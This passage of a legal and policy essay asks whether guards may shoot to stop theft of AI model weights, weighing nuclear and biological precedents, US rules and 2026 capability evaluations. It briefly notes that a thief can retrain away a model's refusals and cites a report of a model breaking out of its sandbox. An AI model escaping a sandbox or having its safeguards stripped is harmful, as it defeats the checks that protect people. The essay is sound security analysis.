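If the guard's supervisor radios that the employee has just copied the unencrypted weights, the chance that the drive holds them and the chance that he can read them may each rise to 90 percent. The expected deaths would then rise to about 57. These numbers are guesses, but judging by them, what the guard knows seems to matter about as much as how dangerous the model is. The guard would get that knowledge from whoever monitors the servers, and if they spot the copying while the employee is still in the building, they can usually lock the doors.

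The Energy Department solved a similar problem in 1985 by letting guards rely on what is in the room, but a room that holds model weights is much weaker evidence of what a thief has than a plutonium vault is. Suppose a developer kept the weights in one room and forbade anyone to bring in a drive or phone. Someone who came out with a drive would have broken a rule, and the guard would have good reason to search him, tackle him and take the drive. But he might have copied only error logs or his own notes. If he had pulled the drive out of a rack, it might hold only a useless fragment, because developers spread a large model over many machines.

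### What encryption changes

A model's developer can prepare defenses short of deadly force that a plutonium plant can't. One is encryption, which scrambles a file so that only someone with the key, a short string of digits, can read it. If the developer keeps the key in separate hardware, a thief who runs off with the drive can't use what he took. Shooting him would protect nobody, as with the thief in an earlier example who stole a container of lead.

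Encryption also gives the developer a remedy after the theft. The developer can re-encrypt its own copy under a new key and destroy the old key, which makes the stolen file permanently useless unless the thief already has that key. No similar remedy exists for stolen plutonium.

Encryption has two weak points. A key is short enough to write on a scrap of paper, and an employee who has both the key and the drive can decrypt the weights. And a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a hacker who controls that computer may be able to copy them in readable form. Some chips keep the decrypted weights inside protected hardware, but RAND lists breaking into such hardware as one of its 38 methods. Encryption therefore works better against someone who steals a drive or a server, which a guard might see, than against a remote intruder, whom a guard couldn't shoot.

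Developers can also restrict what their staff can do. RAND's Level 3 includes interfaces that let people use a model without copying the whole file. For Level 5, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings that would run a model while protecting it from the strongest governments. They would strictly limit who can enter, keep different parts of the system in separate compartments, and use links that carry data in only one direction. RAND says developers could build them now with proven technology. It recommends them mainly for national security and emergency response, because fixed software and limited connections would make them awkward for ordinary business. Companies that sell access to a model need it online all the time.

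These measures also matter to the ethics of shooting. A company that leaves an unencrypted copy of a dangerous model on an office computer and posts an armed guard at the door has made shooting more necessary than it had to be, as has a government that skimps on the barriers around its plutonium.

### The briefcases at Los Alamos

According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the company's o3 model. The laboratory was going to run the model on its Venado supercomputer.

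This delivery is well known, but the public evidence for it is limited. Vox's reporter visited the laboratory in January 2026, about eight months after the delivery, and did not say who had told him about the briefcases. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed the installation in August 2025, when it announced that Venado was running o3 on a classified network, but the announcement does not mention briefcases or guards.

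*The classified frontier* says someone had to carry the weights in because the classified network has no connection to the internet. The dates don't quite fit, because Vox reports that Venado moved to that network in August, three months after the delivery. The laboratory says only that the move happened "earlier this year". But Vox also describes the laboratory's computers in general as cut off from the internet, so OpenAI may have had to deliver the weights by hand even in May.

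A robbery of that delivery would have resembled the theft of plutonium more closely than almost any other theft of weights. The escorts presumably knew what was in the briefcases, and a thief would have had to take them by hand. If he had been armed, the escorts could have fired to protect themselves. If an unarmed man had snatched a briefcase and run, being armed would have given the escorts no more right to shoot him than armored-car guards have to shoot a man running off with cash. If OpenAI had encrypted the files and sent the key separately, as a careful company would, the thief would have gotten nothing he could use.

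### Why copying can also be a reason to shoot

Because nobody can recall a copy, one can also argue for stopping the first one by almost any means. If a thief escapes with plutonium, the police may have months to find him before anyone can make a bomb. If he escapes with unencrypted weights, he can post them online that night, and anyone who wants them can keep them forever. According to RAND, a person needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the structure that the weights fit into), which he may be able to infer from the weights themselves. RAND cited a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4 and an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) to run a model.

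For a few minutes, then, one person may hold the only stolen copy, and stopping him may prevent all the harm that would follow. If the model is as dangerous as plutonium and nothing else can stop him, the case for shooting him is stronger than for shooting the plutonium thief, because there will be no second chance. This argument is serious, and the difficulty of recognizing a drive is no objection to it when the guard knows what the thief is carrying.

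This argument covers very few thefts, however. It applies only to a thief who is physically present, has the first copy, can read it, and can't be stopped any other way. It no longer applies once he connects to a network, because shooting him after that prevents nothing. It therefore can't support a rule like the Energy Department's for people who have already gotten away with nuclear material.

### Germs, bomb designs and codes

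Germs can also be copied. Someone who steals a drop of anthrax culture leaves the laboratory's stock almost untouched, and he can grow more and give it to others. The Pentagon nevertheless lists select agents as inherently dangerous property. Anyone who accepts the rule for germs therefore can't reject one for weights just because weights can be copied or because the owner keeps the original.

The best reason to treat stolen anthrax differently from copied weights is that a person has to carry the vial, so the theft happens where there are guards. Weights can be sent over a network. Growing a dangerous quantity of anthrax also takes time and equipment, which gives the police a chance to find the culture first. The difference is less clear when it comes to recognizing a theft, because a guard can't see whether a vial holds anthrax or water. But few people have an innocent reason to run out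 of a high-security laboratory with a vial, whereas nearly everyone leaves work with a phone. A drive that someone has just filled with readable weights is fairly similar to the vial, which gives some support for protecting it in the same way. The comparison doesn't support protecting weights that way against other kinds of theft.

Other kinds of secret information are closer to weights:

| Stolen thing | Can a thief send it over a network? | What he still needs to do harm | What the owner can do afterwards |
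|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | No | A bomb design, explosives and skill | Find it and take it back |
| Select agent | No | Equipment to grow and spread it | Take it back before he grows more |
| Bomb design | Yes | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Guard the nuclear material |
| Sensitive codes | Yes | Access to the system that accepts them | Change the codes |
| Genome of a dangerous virus | Yes | A laboratory able to build the virus | Control the supply of made-to-order DNA |
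| Unencrypted weights | Yes | Computers, and whatever else the harm requires | Very little |

The smallpox genome is a useful comparison because governments treat it so differently from the virus. Scientists published the genome in the 1990s, and its roughly 186,000 letters would fit in less than 50 kilobytes. The virus remains in two heavily guarded laboratories. The Pentagon's category covers the organism, so a guard could shoot to stop someone from stealing a vial of a select agent but not to stop him from copying its sequence off a screen.

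Weights are more dangerous than most of these in that a thief can rent the computers needed to run them. A thief with a bomb design still has to find plutonium, which is scarce and well guarded. This difference weakens the argument that weights should not be protected with deadly force because the Energy Department's rule leaves out bomb designs. That omission is still a good precedent for a guard at the door, because a drive full of bomb drawings looks the same as a drive full of weights.

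Weights are also easier to secure than the techniques for making better models. Developers can keep weights on a few servers, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that the techniques also exist in documents, messages and people's heads, and can leak in a conversation. They found 44 ways to steal the techniques. An engineer who leaves for a rival can carry several years' worth of them in her memory, where a guard's search would not find them.

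## Whether model weights meet the present legal definitions

No American rule on deadly force mentions model weights. Two of the Pentagon's definitions are broad enough to cover them, but only if the President or a commander first makes a decision that neither is publicly known to have made. The Energy Department's rule is too narrow to cover them.

### Assets vital to national security

A vital asset need not belong to the Defense Department, so a company's ownership of the model doesn't disqualify it. The word "property" in the definition is slightly unclear because the department's glossary also defines "DoD property" as real property, meaning land and buildings. That meaning can't apply here, since the examples of vital assets include nuclear weapons. American courts also treat trade secrets as property, and unreleased weights are normally a trade secret.

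Only the President can designate an asset as vital, so it is not enough for a company to call its model dangerous or for an agency to classify the weights as secret. The Department of the Navy's *SECNAVINST 5500.37* (2019) requires that assets be "specifically designated" as vital and that senior officials keep current lists of them. A Marine guarding a server room should therefore be able to find out beforehand whether the weights inside are on a list.

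The President must also find that the theft would seriously jeopardize a defense mission, which is harder to show when the thief only makes a copy. If someone copies a model that the Navy uses to find flaws in an enemy's networks, the Navy's own model works as well as before. The mission suffers only if the copy reaches the enemy, who could use it to find and close the same flaws. The Pentagon's 1992 directive suited copied files better because it also covered the "compromise" of an asset.

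Even if the mission suffered, the Navy's model, like a prototype radar, would probably not meet the remaining condition, an imminent threat of death or serious injury. A model that gave whoever obtained it practical help with a biological weapon might meet this condition, depending on how much help it gave and how soon someone could use that help.

If the President designated a set of weights, a guard could still fire only to prevent "actual theft or sabotage", and American law is inconsistent about whether copying a file is theft. In *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), a federal appeals court reversed the conviction of a Goldman Sachs programmer who had uploaded the bank's trading code to an outside server. The court held that he had not stolen "goods", since he took no physical object and the bank still had its code. But the federal statute on theft of trade secrets expressly covers people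 who copy, download or upload them without permission. The Pentagon's drafters did not define theft, so a lawyer could cite either approach. Taking a government-owned drive that holds the weights avoids this question, because the drive itself is stolen.

The term "sabotage" is easier to apply to model weights. Someone who secretly alters a designated model so that it fails in a crisis or obeys him has sabotaged it in the ordinary sense of the word. But shooting him would seldom be necessary, because staff could disconnect the model and restore a clean copy.

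### Dangerous property and critical infrastructure

An on-scene commander could declare weights inherently dangerous property without asking the President. Unlike the missiles and toxins among the directive's examples, weights can't kill anyone unless someone runs them on a computer and acts on the results, though this isn't a decisive objection, since ammunition needs a gun and plutonium needs a bomb design. The more serious problem is that a lieutenant can recognize a missile but would have to rely on people who had tested a model to know what it can do.

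A commander's decision also has no effect on guards outside the Defense Department, and it may not cover the department's own contract guards. The directive applies to contractors who carry guns under Pentagon contracts, but its clauses on property authorize "DoD personnel" to shoot, and the glossary limits that term to service members and civilian employees. The directive also requires these contracts to make the guards follow state law. If a contract guard shot a thief to save a drive, the thief's family could argue that the exception didn't apply to the guard.

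The category of national critical infrastructure does little to protect weights from theft. The President might designate a data center if, for example, hospitals or the power grid came to depend on it. Soldiers guarding it could then use deadly force to stop someone from blowing it up. But the clause covers only sabotage and destruction, so it would not apply to someone who only copies a model.

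### The Energy Department's closed list

Part 1047 lets guards use deadly force to protect nuclear weapons and special nuclear material, and no official can extend this to model weights by designating them. The Atomic Energy Act allows the government to classify other substances as special nuclear material, but only if they can release substantial quantities of atomic energy.

The department would therefore have to amend the rule and explain why guards may kill to protect a model but not to protect the drawings of a warhead. The Attorney General would have to approve the guidelines. Opponents could fairly question whether a statute about atomic energy lets the department make such a rule.

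### The same drive in three places

Suppose an unarmed employee runs out of a building at night with a drive that holds a readable copy of a dangerous model. If the guards know what is on the drive and can stop him only by shooting, whether they may fire depends on whose building it is.

Private guards at a company's data center can rely only on their state's ordinary law to justify using force. In most states, they may tackle a thief who is carrying off a drive of model weights, but they may not shoot him to stop the theft. In Texas, guards who shoot him may have a defense under the state's exception for nighttime theft, which covers a drive but probably not a file sent over a network.

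If the President designated the company's model as a vital asset, the company's guards would gain no new authority to use deadly force, because the directive doesn't govern them. The Pentagon would have to post its own people at the data center. The directive lets the Pentagon arm people away from military property after coordinating with the local police, but it doesn't give them the right to enter a company's building.

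A Defense Department restricted area can itself be a vital asset if the President has designated it and it holds sensitive codes or special access programs. If a secret program to build an AI weapon occupies such an area, its weights are probably part of what the President meant to protect. The case for covering the weights is weaker if the President designated the area because of its codes and the staff later installed a commercial model there to summarize documents. It makes more sense to require that the stolen item be connected to the President's reasons for designating the area, although a literal reading of the designation might cover anything in the room. A guard who doesn't know whether a drive holds the codes or the commercial model could still reasonably fear that the codes were being stolen.

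Energy Department guards at national laboratories follow part 1047. Los Alamos has run OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network since 2025. If someone ran off with a drive holding its weights, the guards could chase and arrest him, but they could not shoot him to save the drive, even though other guards at the same laboratory may shoot to protect plutonium. Their only argument for shooting would be that he "otherwise indicates" a significant threat to life, as it would be for a thief fleeing with bomb designs. That argument is weak in both cases, though somewhat better for weights because the thief can rent the computers he needs to run them.

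| Place | Guards | May they shoot to keep the drive? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company data center | Private guards | No in most states; perhaps in Texas at night | A change in state law, or Pentagon guards and a Presidential designation |
| Defense Department restricted area | Service members, civilian employees or contractors | Perhaps, if the President's designation of the area extends to the weights | A designation that names the weights |
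| National laboratory | Energy Department protective force officers | Almost certainly not | An amendment to part 1047 |

### What the administration did in 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order on the most capable AI models. Its policy statement includes protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". That could be a reason to designate model weights as vital assets, but the order's main purpose is to give the government early access to new models.

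The order created a category called the "covered frontier model". According to the National Law Review, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), a Defense Department intelligence agency, decides which models belong in it based on classified tests of abilities such as automated hacking. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Participating developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Earlier drafts allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

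Classifying a model as a covered frontier model does not make it a vital asset. The NSA director, rather than the President, decides which models are covered, and the tests measure what a model can do, not whether its theft would cripple a defense mission or put lives in imminent danger. The President could use the NSA's list as a starting point for his own designations.

The National Law Review's account of the order includes nothing about guards or force. The order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers. This would cover a thief who sent AI agents to hack a developer, but not the employee with the drive.

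Three days later Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on AI in the national security agencies. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) quotes its policy: to "accelerate the development and use of AI for national security applications". The memorandum may indirectly affect the use of deadly force, because as the military uses more frontier models, more copies will sit in restricted areas where guards already have property exceptions.

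The government intervened most directly on June 12, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't readily tell which users were foreign, so it shut the models off for everybody. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, and that the department lifted it on June 30. Officials evidently thought that access to a model could threaten national security, but they relied on export law, which the government enforces with licenses and penalties and which gives guards no additional power to shoot.

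The June 2 order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework for testing models. The administration refused to publish it, according to Leicht, in *Locked Down*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on October 13 and that the question of which models it covers remained open. Outsiders therefore can't check whether it deals with guards, though a framework for testing models before release probably wouldn't authorize shooting.

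### Bills on stolen weights

Representative Robert Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) dealt with the theft of weights more explicitly. Its list of AI security risks included theft by a "covered nation", a statutory term for adversaries such as China and Russia, and, as a separate item, unauthorized "extraction or copying of model weights". The separate item suggests that the drafters did not want to rely on the word "theft". But the amendment would have addressed these risks by relaxing antitrust law, so that companies could share information and agree to delay dangerous models.

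Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers of certain models to report stolen weights to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering the theft, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Such a report might help investigators, but guards would have only minutes to stop the theft. The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The wording resembles the Pentagon's test of an imminent threat, but the bill would apply it to developers rather than to thieves.

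*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and that leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December 1, Trahan was rewriting the Frontier Act to require more reporting and audits, and members of both parties wanted the annual defense bill to limit chip exports. The defense bill would be a natural place for a rule on guarding weights, but the proposals for it described in the roundup concern chips.

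### Proposals for government protection

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), on the national security website War on the Rocks, Jason Ross Arnold argued that leading AI companies are "more like private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs" than ordinary businesses. He proposed government-audited data centers, security clearances for staff, and a classification system that treats models as state secrets, all for the most dangerous models. Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos*, a 2026 memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommended technical standards for high-security data centers, a small trial of secure facilities for running models, and voluntary help from the NSA in detecting intruders. Neither text proposes lethal force or mentions armed guards.

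Arnold's comparison of AI companies to private nuclear power plants doesn't imply a right to shoot thieves, because guards at those plants may use deadly force only to protect people. Treating AI companies the same way would bring more and better-armed guards, but no exception for protecting property. Making models state secrets wouldn't create an exception either, since the Energy Department's rule leaves out classified documents.

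Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Just Security, November 30, 2026) that Washington must treat these companies' security as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. If the government responded by posting federal guards at company buildings, their power to shoot thieves would depend on which department employed them. Defense Department guards could rely on a Presidential designation, while Energy Department guards could not.

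*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes treating AI as the country treats nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. Federal agencies would set hazard levels for models, based partly on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories, and independent examiners would check each developer's safeguards. The levels would determine how well a company must protect a model. Officials who wanted a deadly force rule for weights would also need a scale like this, because a guard can't judge a model's hazard on his own. They could limit the rule to models above a stated level, much as part 1047 limits its clause on nuclear material to Category II and above.

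## What capabilities would make stolen weights inherently dangerous

The Pentagon calls property inherently dangerous if it would create an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm in unauthorized hands. The drafters could stop there because everyone knows roughly what a missile does. Officials who wanted to cover model weights would have to turn the phrase into questions that somebody could test:

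- How many people could die?
- How many steps remain between having the property and killing someone with it?
- What does the thief have to add, such as computers, skill or materials?
- How much does the theft give him that he could not get openly?
- How long does that advantage last?

The Pentagon's definition doesn't mention whether the stolen property lets the thief do anything other people can't, presumably because weapons such as missiles can't be downloaded. But if anyone can get the same thing for free, shooting the thief saves nobody, so the mass-casualty argument doesn't support the shooting.

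### Scoring four kinds of stolen property

In the table below, a score of 3 means the strongest support for deadly force and 0 means none. The scores are rough judgments that apply to a thief who has enough plutonium for one bomb, or a readable copy of the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time).

| Test | Plutonium | Select agent | Portable missile | Frontier model, for hacking | Frontier model, for biological weapons |
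|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible deaths | 3: up to hundreds of thousands | 2: a few to very many, depending on the agent | 1: about one airliner | 1: indirect, probably few per attack | 3: as many as the weapon could kill |
| Steps remaining | 1: build, deliver and detonate a bomb | 2: grow it and spread it | 3: aim and fire | 2: break in, then disable something vital | 0: nearly every step |
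| What the thief must add | 1: a design, explosives and skill | 1: equipment and skill | 3: some practice | 2: rented computers and a little skill | 1: computers, a laboratory, materials and skill |
| Advantage over what is openly available | 3: nobody sells it | 2: some agents occur in nature | 3: nobody sells it legally | 1: free models come close | 1: probably the same |
| How long the advantage lasts | 3: as long as he has it | 2: as long as he keeps it alive | 2: until the parts fail | 1: months | 1: probably months |

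Adding up the columns would be a mistake, because a very low score on one test can cancel high scores on the others. The missile can kill only about as many people as an airliner holds, but the thief could fire it the same evening. The plutonium could kill a thousand times as many, but only after a long project that might fail.

The model has two columns because hacking and germ weapons are different threats. A thief could rent computers and start attacking networks within days, but people would die only if he disabled something they depended on, such as a hospital or a power grid. A biological weapon could kill an enormous number of people, but the weights would give him only advice on making one. A would-be maker of germ weapons lacks other things too, whereas someone who steals plutonium has the hardest part of a bomb to get.

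### The evidence on biological weapons

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, reporting its abilities and risks. The company uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. According to the summary *CB Threat Models*, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons of catastrophic potential and use them. CB-2 concerns new weapons. Under the current wording, as described in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon.

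In June 2026 Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not reach CB-2, a judgment it called "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In July Anthropic placed Opus 5 above CB-1 and below CB-2, and it later treated Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities.

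A CB-1 finding sounds like the Pentagon's definition because it describes ordinary graduates obtaining catastrophic weapons. But when Anthropic treats a model as having these capabilities, it decides to apply certain protections without estimating how many attackers would succeed. CB-1 would also be an awkward threshold for a rule on deadly force because it covers so many models, including one from Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet line.

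CB-2 would be a narrower line, but it is harder to check. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1, which it released in September, could not give a well-resourced team the specialized expertise that a new weapon requires. In a review posted on the forum LessWrong, MCNAIR noted that this finding depends heavily on labor-intensive tests. To the reviewers' knowledge, the company had last introduced an automated CB-2 test in May. Labor-intensive tests are slow, and a government would have to repeat them for every new model.

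The best public experiment found much less danger than the CB-1 label suggests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week study in the summer of 2025, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory without human guidance. Their tasks modeled how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models.

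The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be chance. Among people with AI, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without it, and people with AI usually got further through each procedure before failing. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean AI reduced success, to 2.62 times.

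The developers' safety classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests, were off during the trial, so the participants were closer to a thief's position than an ordinary customer would be. In other ways the trial is weak evidence of what a thief could do. The models date from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are much better. The participants were novices working alone, whereas Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5 concerns well-resourced attackers. A thief would also have to find a laboratory and materials, obtain a dangerous germ, grow a large quantity and spread it, while the participants were given the laboratory and materials and did not have to do the rest.

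The 1.4 figure allows a rough comparison with plutonium. Suppose a thief with the weights has an even chance of getting away, and there is then one chance in a hundred that the model reaches a group trying to make a germ that would kill 100,000 people. Suppose also that the group would succeed one time in a hundred with the internet alone. If the model raises that to 1.42 times in a hundred, the theft leads to about two expected deaths, compared with 140 in the plutonium example. If there is an even chance that another copy has already gotten out, the figure falls to about one, which is no more than the death from shooting the thief. These inputs are guesses, and if the group's chances without the model were one in ten, the result would be ten times higher. The calculation mainly shows that officials would need to know how much a model *adds* to an attacker's chances, which neither CB-1 nor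 CB-2 measures.

### The evidence on hacking

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when told only the goal.

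OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. Astra did far better on this test than the company's previous model and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Working with experts, it also built an attack on a hardened browser that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a single file.

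This is strong evidence about one of the five tests, since a thief with such a model would need very little skill. It is much weaker evidence about deaths, because the Critical threshold measures whether a model can break into computers, and most people who do that want money or information. Another limitation is that OpenAI assessed its own model, although it plans to give outsiders access.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured the same abilities in models from several companies. One of its tests simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever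 seen. But AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and the attacker isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also doesn't measure whether anyone would be hurt.

Defenders can use these models too, which reduces what a thief gains. According to R&D World (2026), about 50 organizations with early access to Mythos used it to search their software for flaws, and it flagged more than 10,000 serious ones that were previously unknown. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. Once a company fixes a flaw, a thief with the same model can no longer use it against people who install the update.

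### What a thief gets that a customer does not

Stealing the weights would give a thief something the public lacks, even though the public can already use these models. Customers send their questions to the developer's computers, so the developer can refuse requests, monitor customers and ban them. In September 2026, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). It could not have cut off a thief who was running a copy on his own machines.

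Anthropic's products show how much safeguards matter. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but its classifiers route most biology research and tasks such as writing exploits to an older model. Organizations have to apply for Mythos. A thief who copied the weights behind Fable would in effect have Mythos without going through that application.

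Developers also train the model itself to refuse some requests, so stolen weights still include this safeguard. According to AISI, however, someone who holds the weights can often easily reverse this training. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking, but that result offers little assurance once a thief can retrain the model.

The tests that matter for theft are the ones developers run with safeguards off, because a company can truthfully call its released product low-risk even if the model's weights would be dangerous in other hands. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* addresses part of this problem by requiring safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

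### How soon free models catch up

AISI's point about refusals also applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download. In May, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months since January 2026. The average gap on its index of general ability was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

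For hacking, the gap is probably somewhat longer. AISI estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October 2026. CAISI, the U.S. government's center for testing AI models, thought that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but that it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

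Suppose the President had designated Anthropic's Opus 4.6 as vital to national security in February 2026 because of its hacking abilities. By June anyone could download GLM-5.2, which did about as well on AISI's tests of specific hacking skills, although it fell short on the longer simulated attacks. A guard who killed someone that summer for stealing Opus 4.6's weights would have been protecting abilities that were mostly available for free. The designation would still have been in force, because designations don't expire under the Pentagon's directive.

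A thief's advantage could last longer than these figures suggest. They measure the time between releases, but a developer has the weights before it releases a model, so someone who steals them early gains the extra months. A sudden jump in capability can also widen the gap. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on hacking, and AISI warned that its own estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match that April's jumps.

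Chinese developers, who make many of the best open-weight models, may also stop releasing their most dangerous abilities. In November 2026, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models and that Alibaba had withheld the weights of its latest one. China's commerce ministry had proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. If developers keep holding back these abilities, the gap in hacking ability could grow even while the general gap stays at about four months, which would strengthen the case for designating a model.

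### Terrorists and foreign governments

A terrorist's theft of a frontier model would fit the Pentagon's definition best, because he wants to kill people. But he would need more than other thieves, beyond the weights themselves, to do harm. A model might make up for his lack of hacking expertise, but for a germ weapon he would still need a laboratory and considerable hands-on skill. He would also have trouble stealing the weights from a company that protects them properly.

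A foreign government is much more likely to succeed in the theft, but it already has computers, laboratories and experts, so it would mainly gain time. Its hackers could look for flaws in American networks before anyone fixed them, and its officers could learn how an American military system based on the model behaves. The Pentagon no longer accepts a military advantage like this as sufficient on its own to justify deadly force. People would die only if the government later used the model in a war or for sabotage.

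Governments mostly use computer break-ins to spy. In November 2026 somebody broke into an unclassified system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to analyze public information. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) cites reports that early signs pointed to China and that the intruders probably used ARTEX, an AI-driven attack tool. No official had named a culprit. The break-in disrupted a network but, as far as anyone has reported, did not endanger a life.

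The government's lead over rivals is also short, and rivals can shorten it without stealing weights. China's best models do about as well on tests as American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Investigators for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" efforts to train Chinese models on the answers of American ones (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). Using deadly force against thieves would not stop those efforts.

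The definitions therefore apply least well to thefts by the most capable thieves. Officials could accept military advantage alone as sufficient, as they did in 1992, but that would also let guards shoot to prevent the theft of fuel and maps.

### What a threshold would need

If officials did want guards to protect weights with deadly force, the rule would need at least these features:

- **Tests without safeguards.** The question is what a thief could do with the file, so testers should remove refusals and classifiers first.
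- **A comparison with the best open-weight model.** Officials should count only the harm that the stolen model makes more likely.
- **An estimate of deaths.** A score on a hacking test is not enough, since the model might be excellent at stealing credit card numbers.
- **A named file in a named place.** Guards would need to know beforehand which room holds readable copies of a listed model.
- **An expiry date.** A designation might last 90 days, which is less than the average lag of four months, and officials could renew it only after checking that no free model had caught up.

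Under these conditions, few models, if any, would qualify on the public evidence as of late 2026. The case is strongest for Astra, because of its hacking abilities, and for Mythos 5, because of Anthropic's warning about well-resourced attackers. But neither company has published an estimate of how many additional deaths a theft would cause.

Someone would have to certify the findings. Developers know their models best, but they are poor candidates because a company might exaggerate the danger to get federal guards at public expense, or play it down to avoid inspections. A company can also change its own thresholds. Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold in 2026 and called the change a clarification, but a guard's right to shoot shouldn't depend on a private company's wording.

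The NSA already tests frontier models under the June 2 executive order, but only for hacking, so someone else would have to judge their biological capabilities. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the order's framework also leaves out open models, and an agency that tests only closed models can't tell when a designation is out of date. CAISI would be a better choice for checking this, since it has already compared open and closed models. The President or the commander would still make the legal decision, but neither should be able to designate a model that no independent tester had found dangerous.

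The necessity condition would still apply, and a developer, unlike a plutonium plant, can wait to create the weights until it can protect them. In late November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, partly to better protect its weights. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), he called this a precaution and not a response to any incident.

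### Objections to designating weights

Someone a guard sees leaving with a drive is most likely an employee. Two recent cases involved insiders at AI companies. In October 2026 the police arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. In January a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. As Mint's *AI national security threat* describes them, neither case involved weights or any danger to life, and the authorities arrested and prosecuted both men in the ordinary way. A guard with authority to shoot might well have feared that someone like the Google engineer was leaving with dangerous weights.

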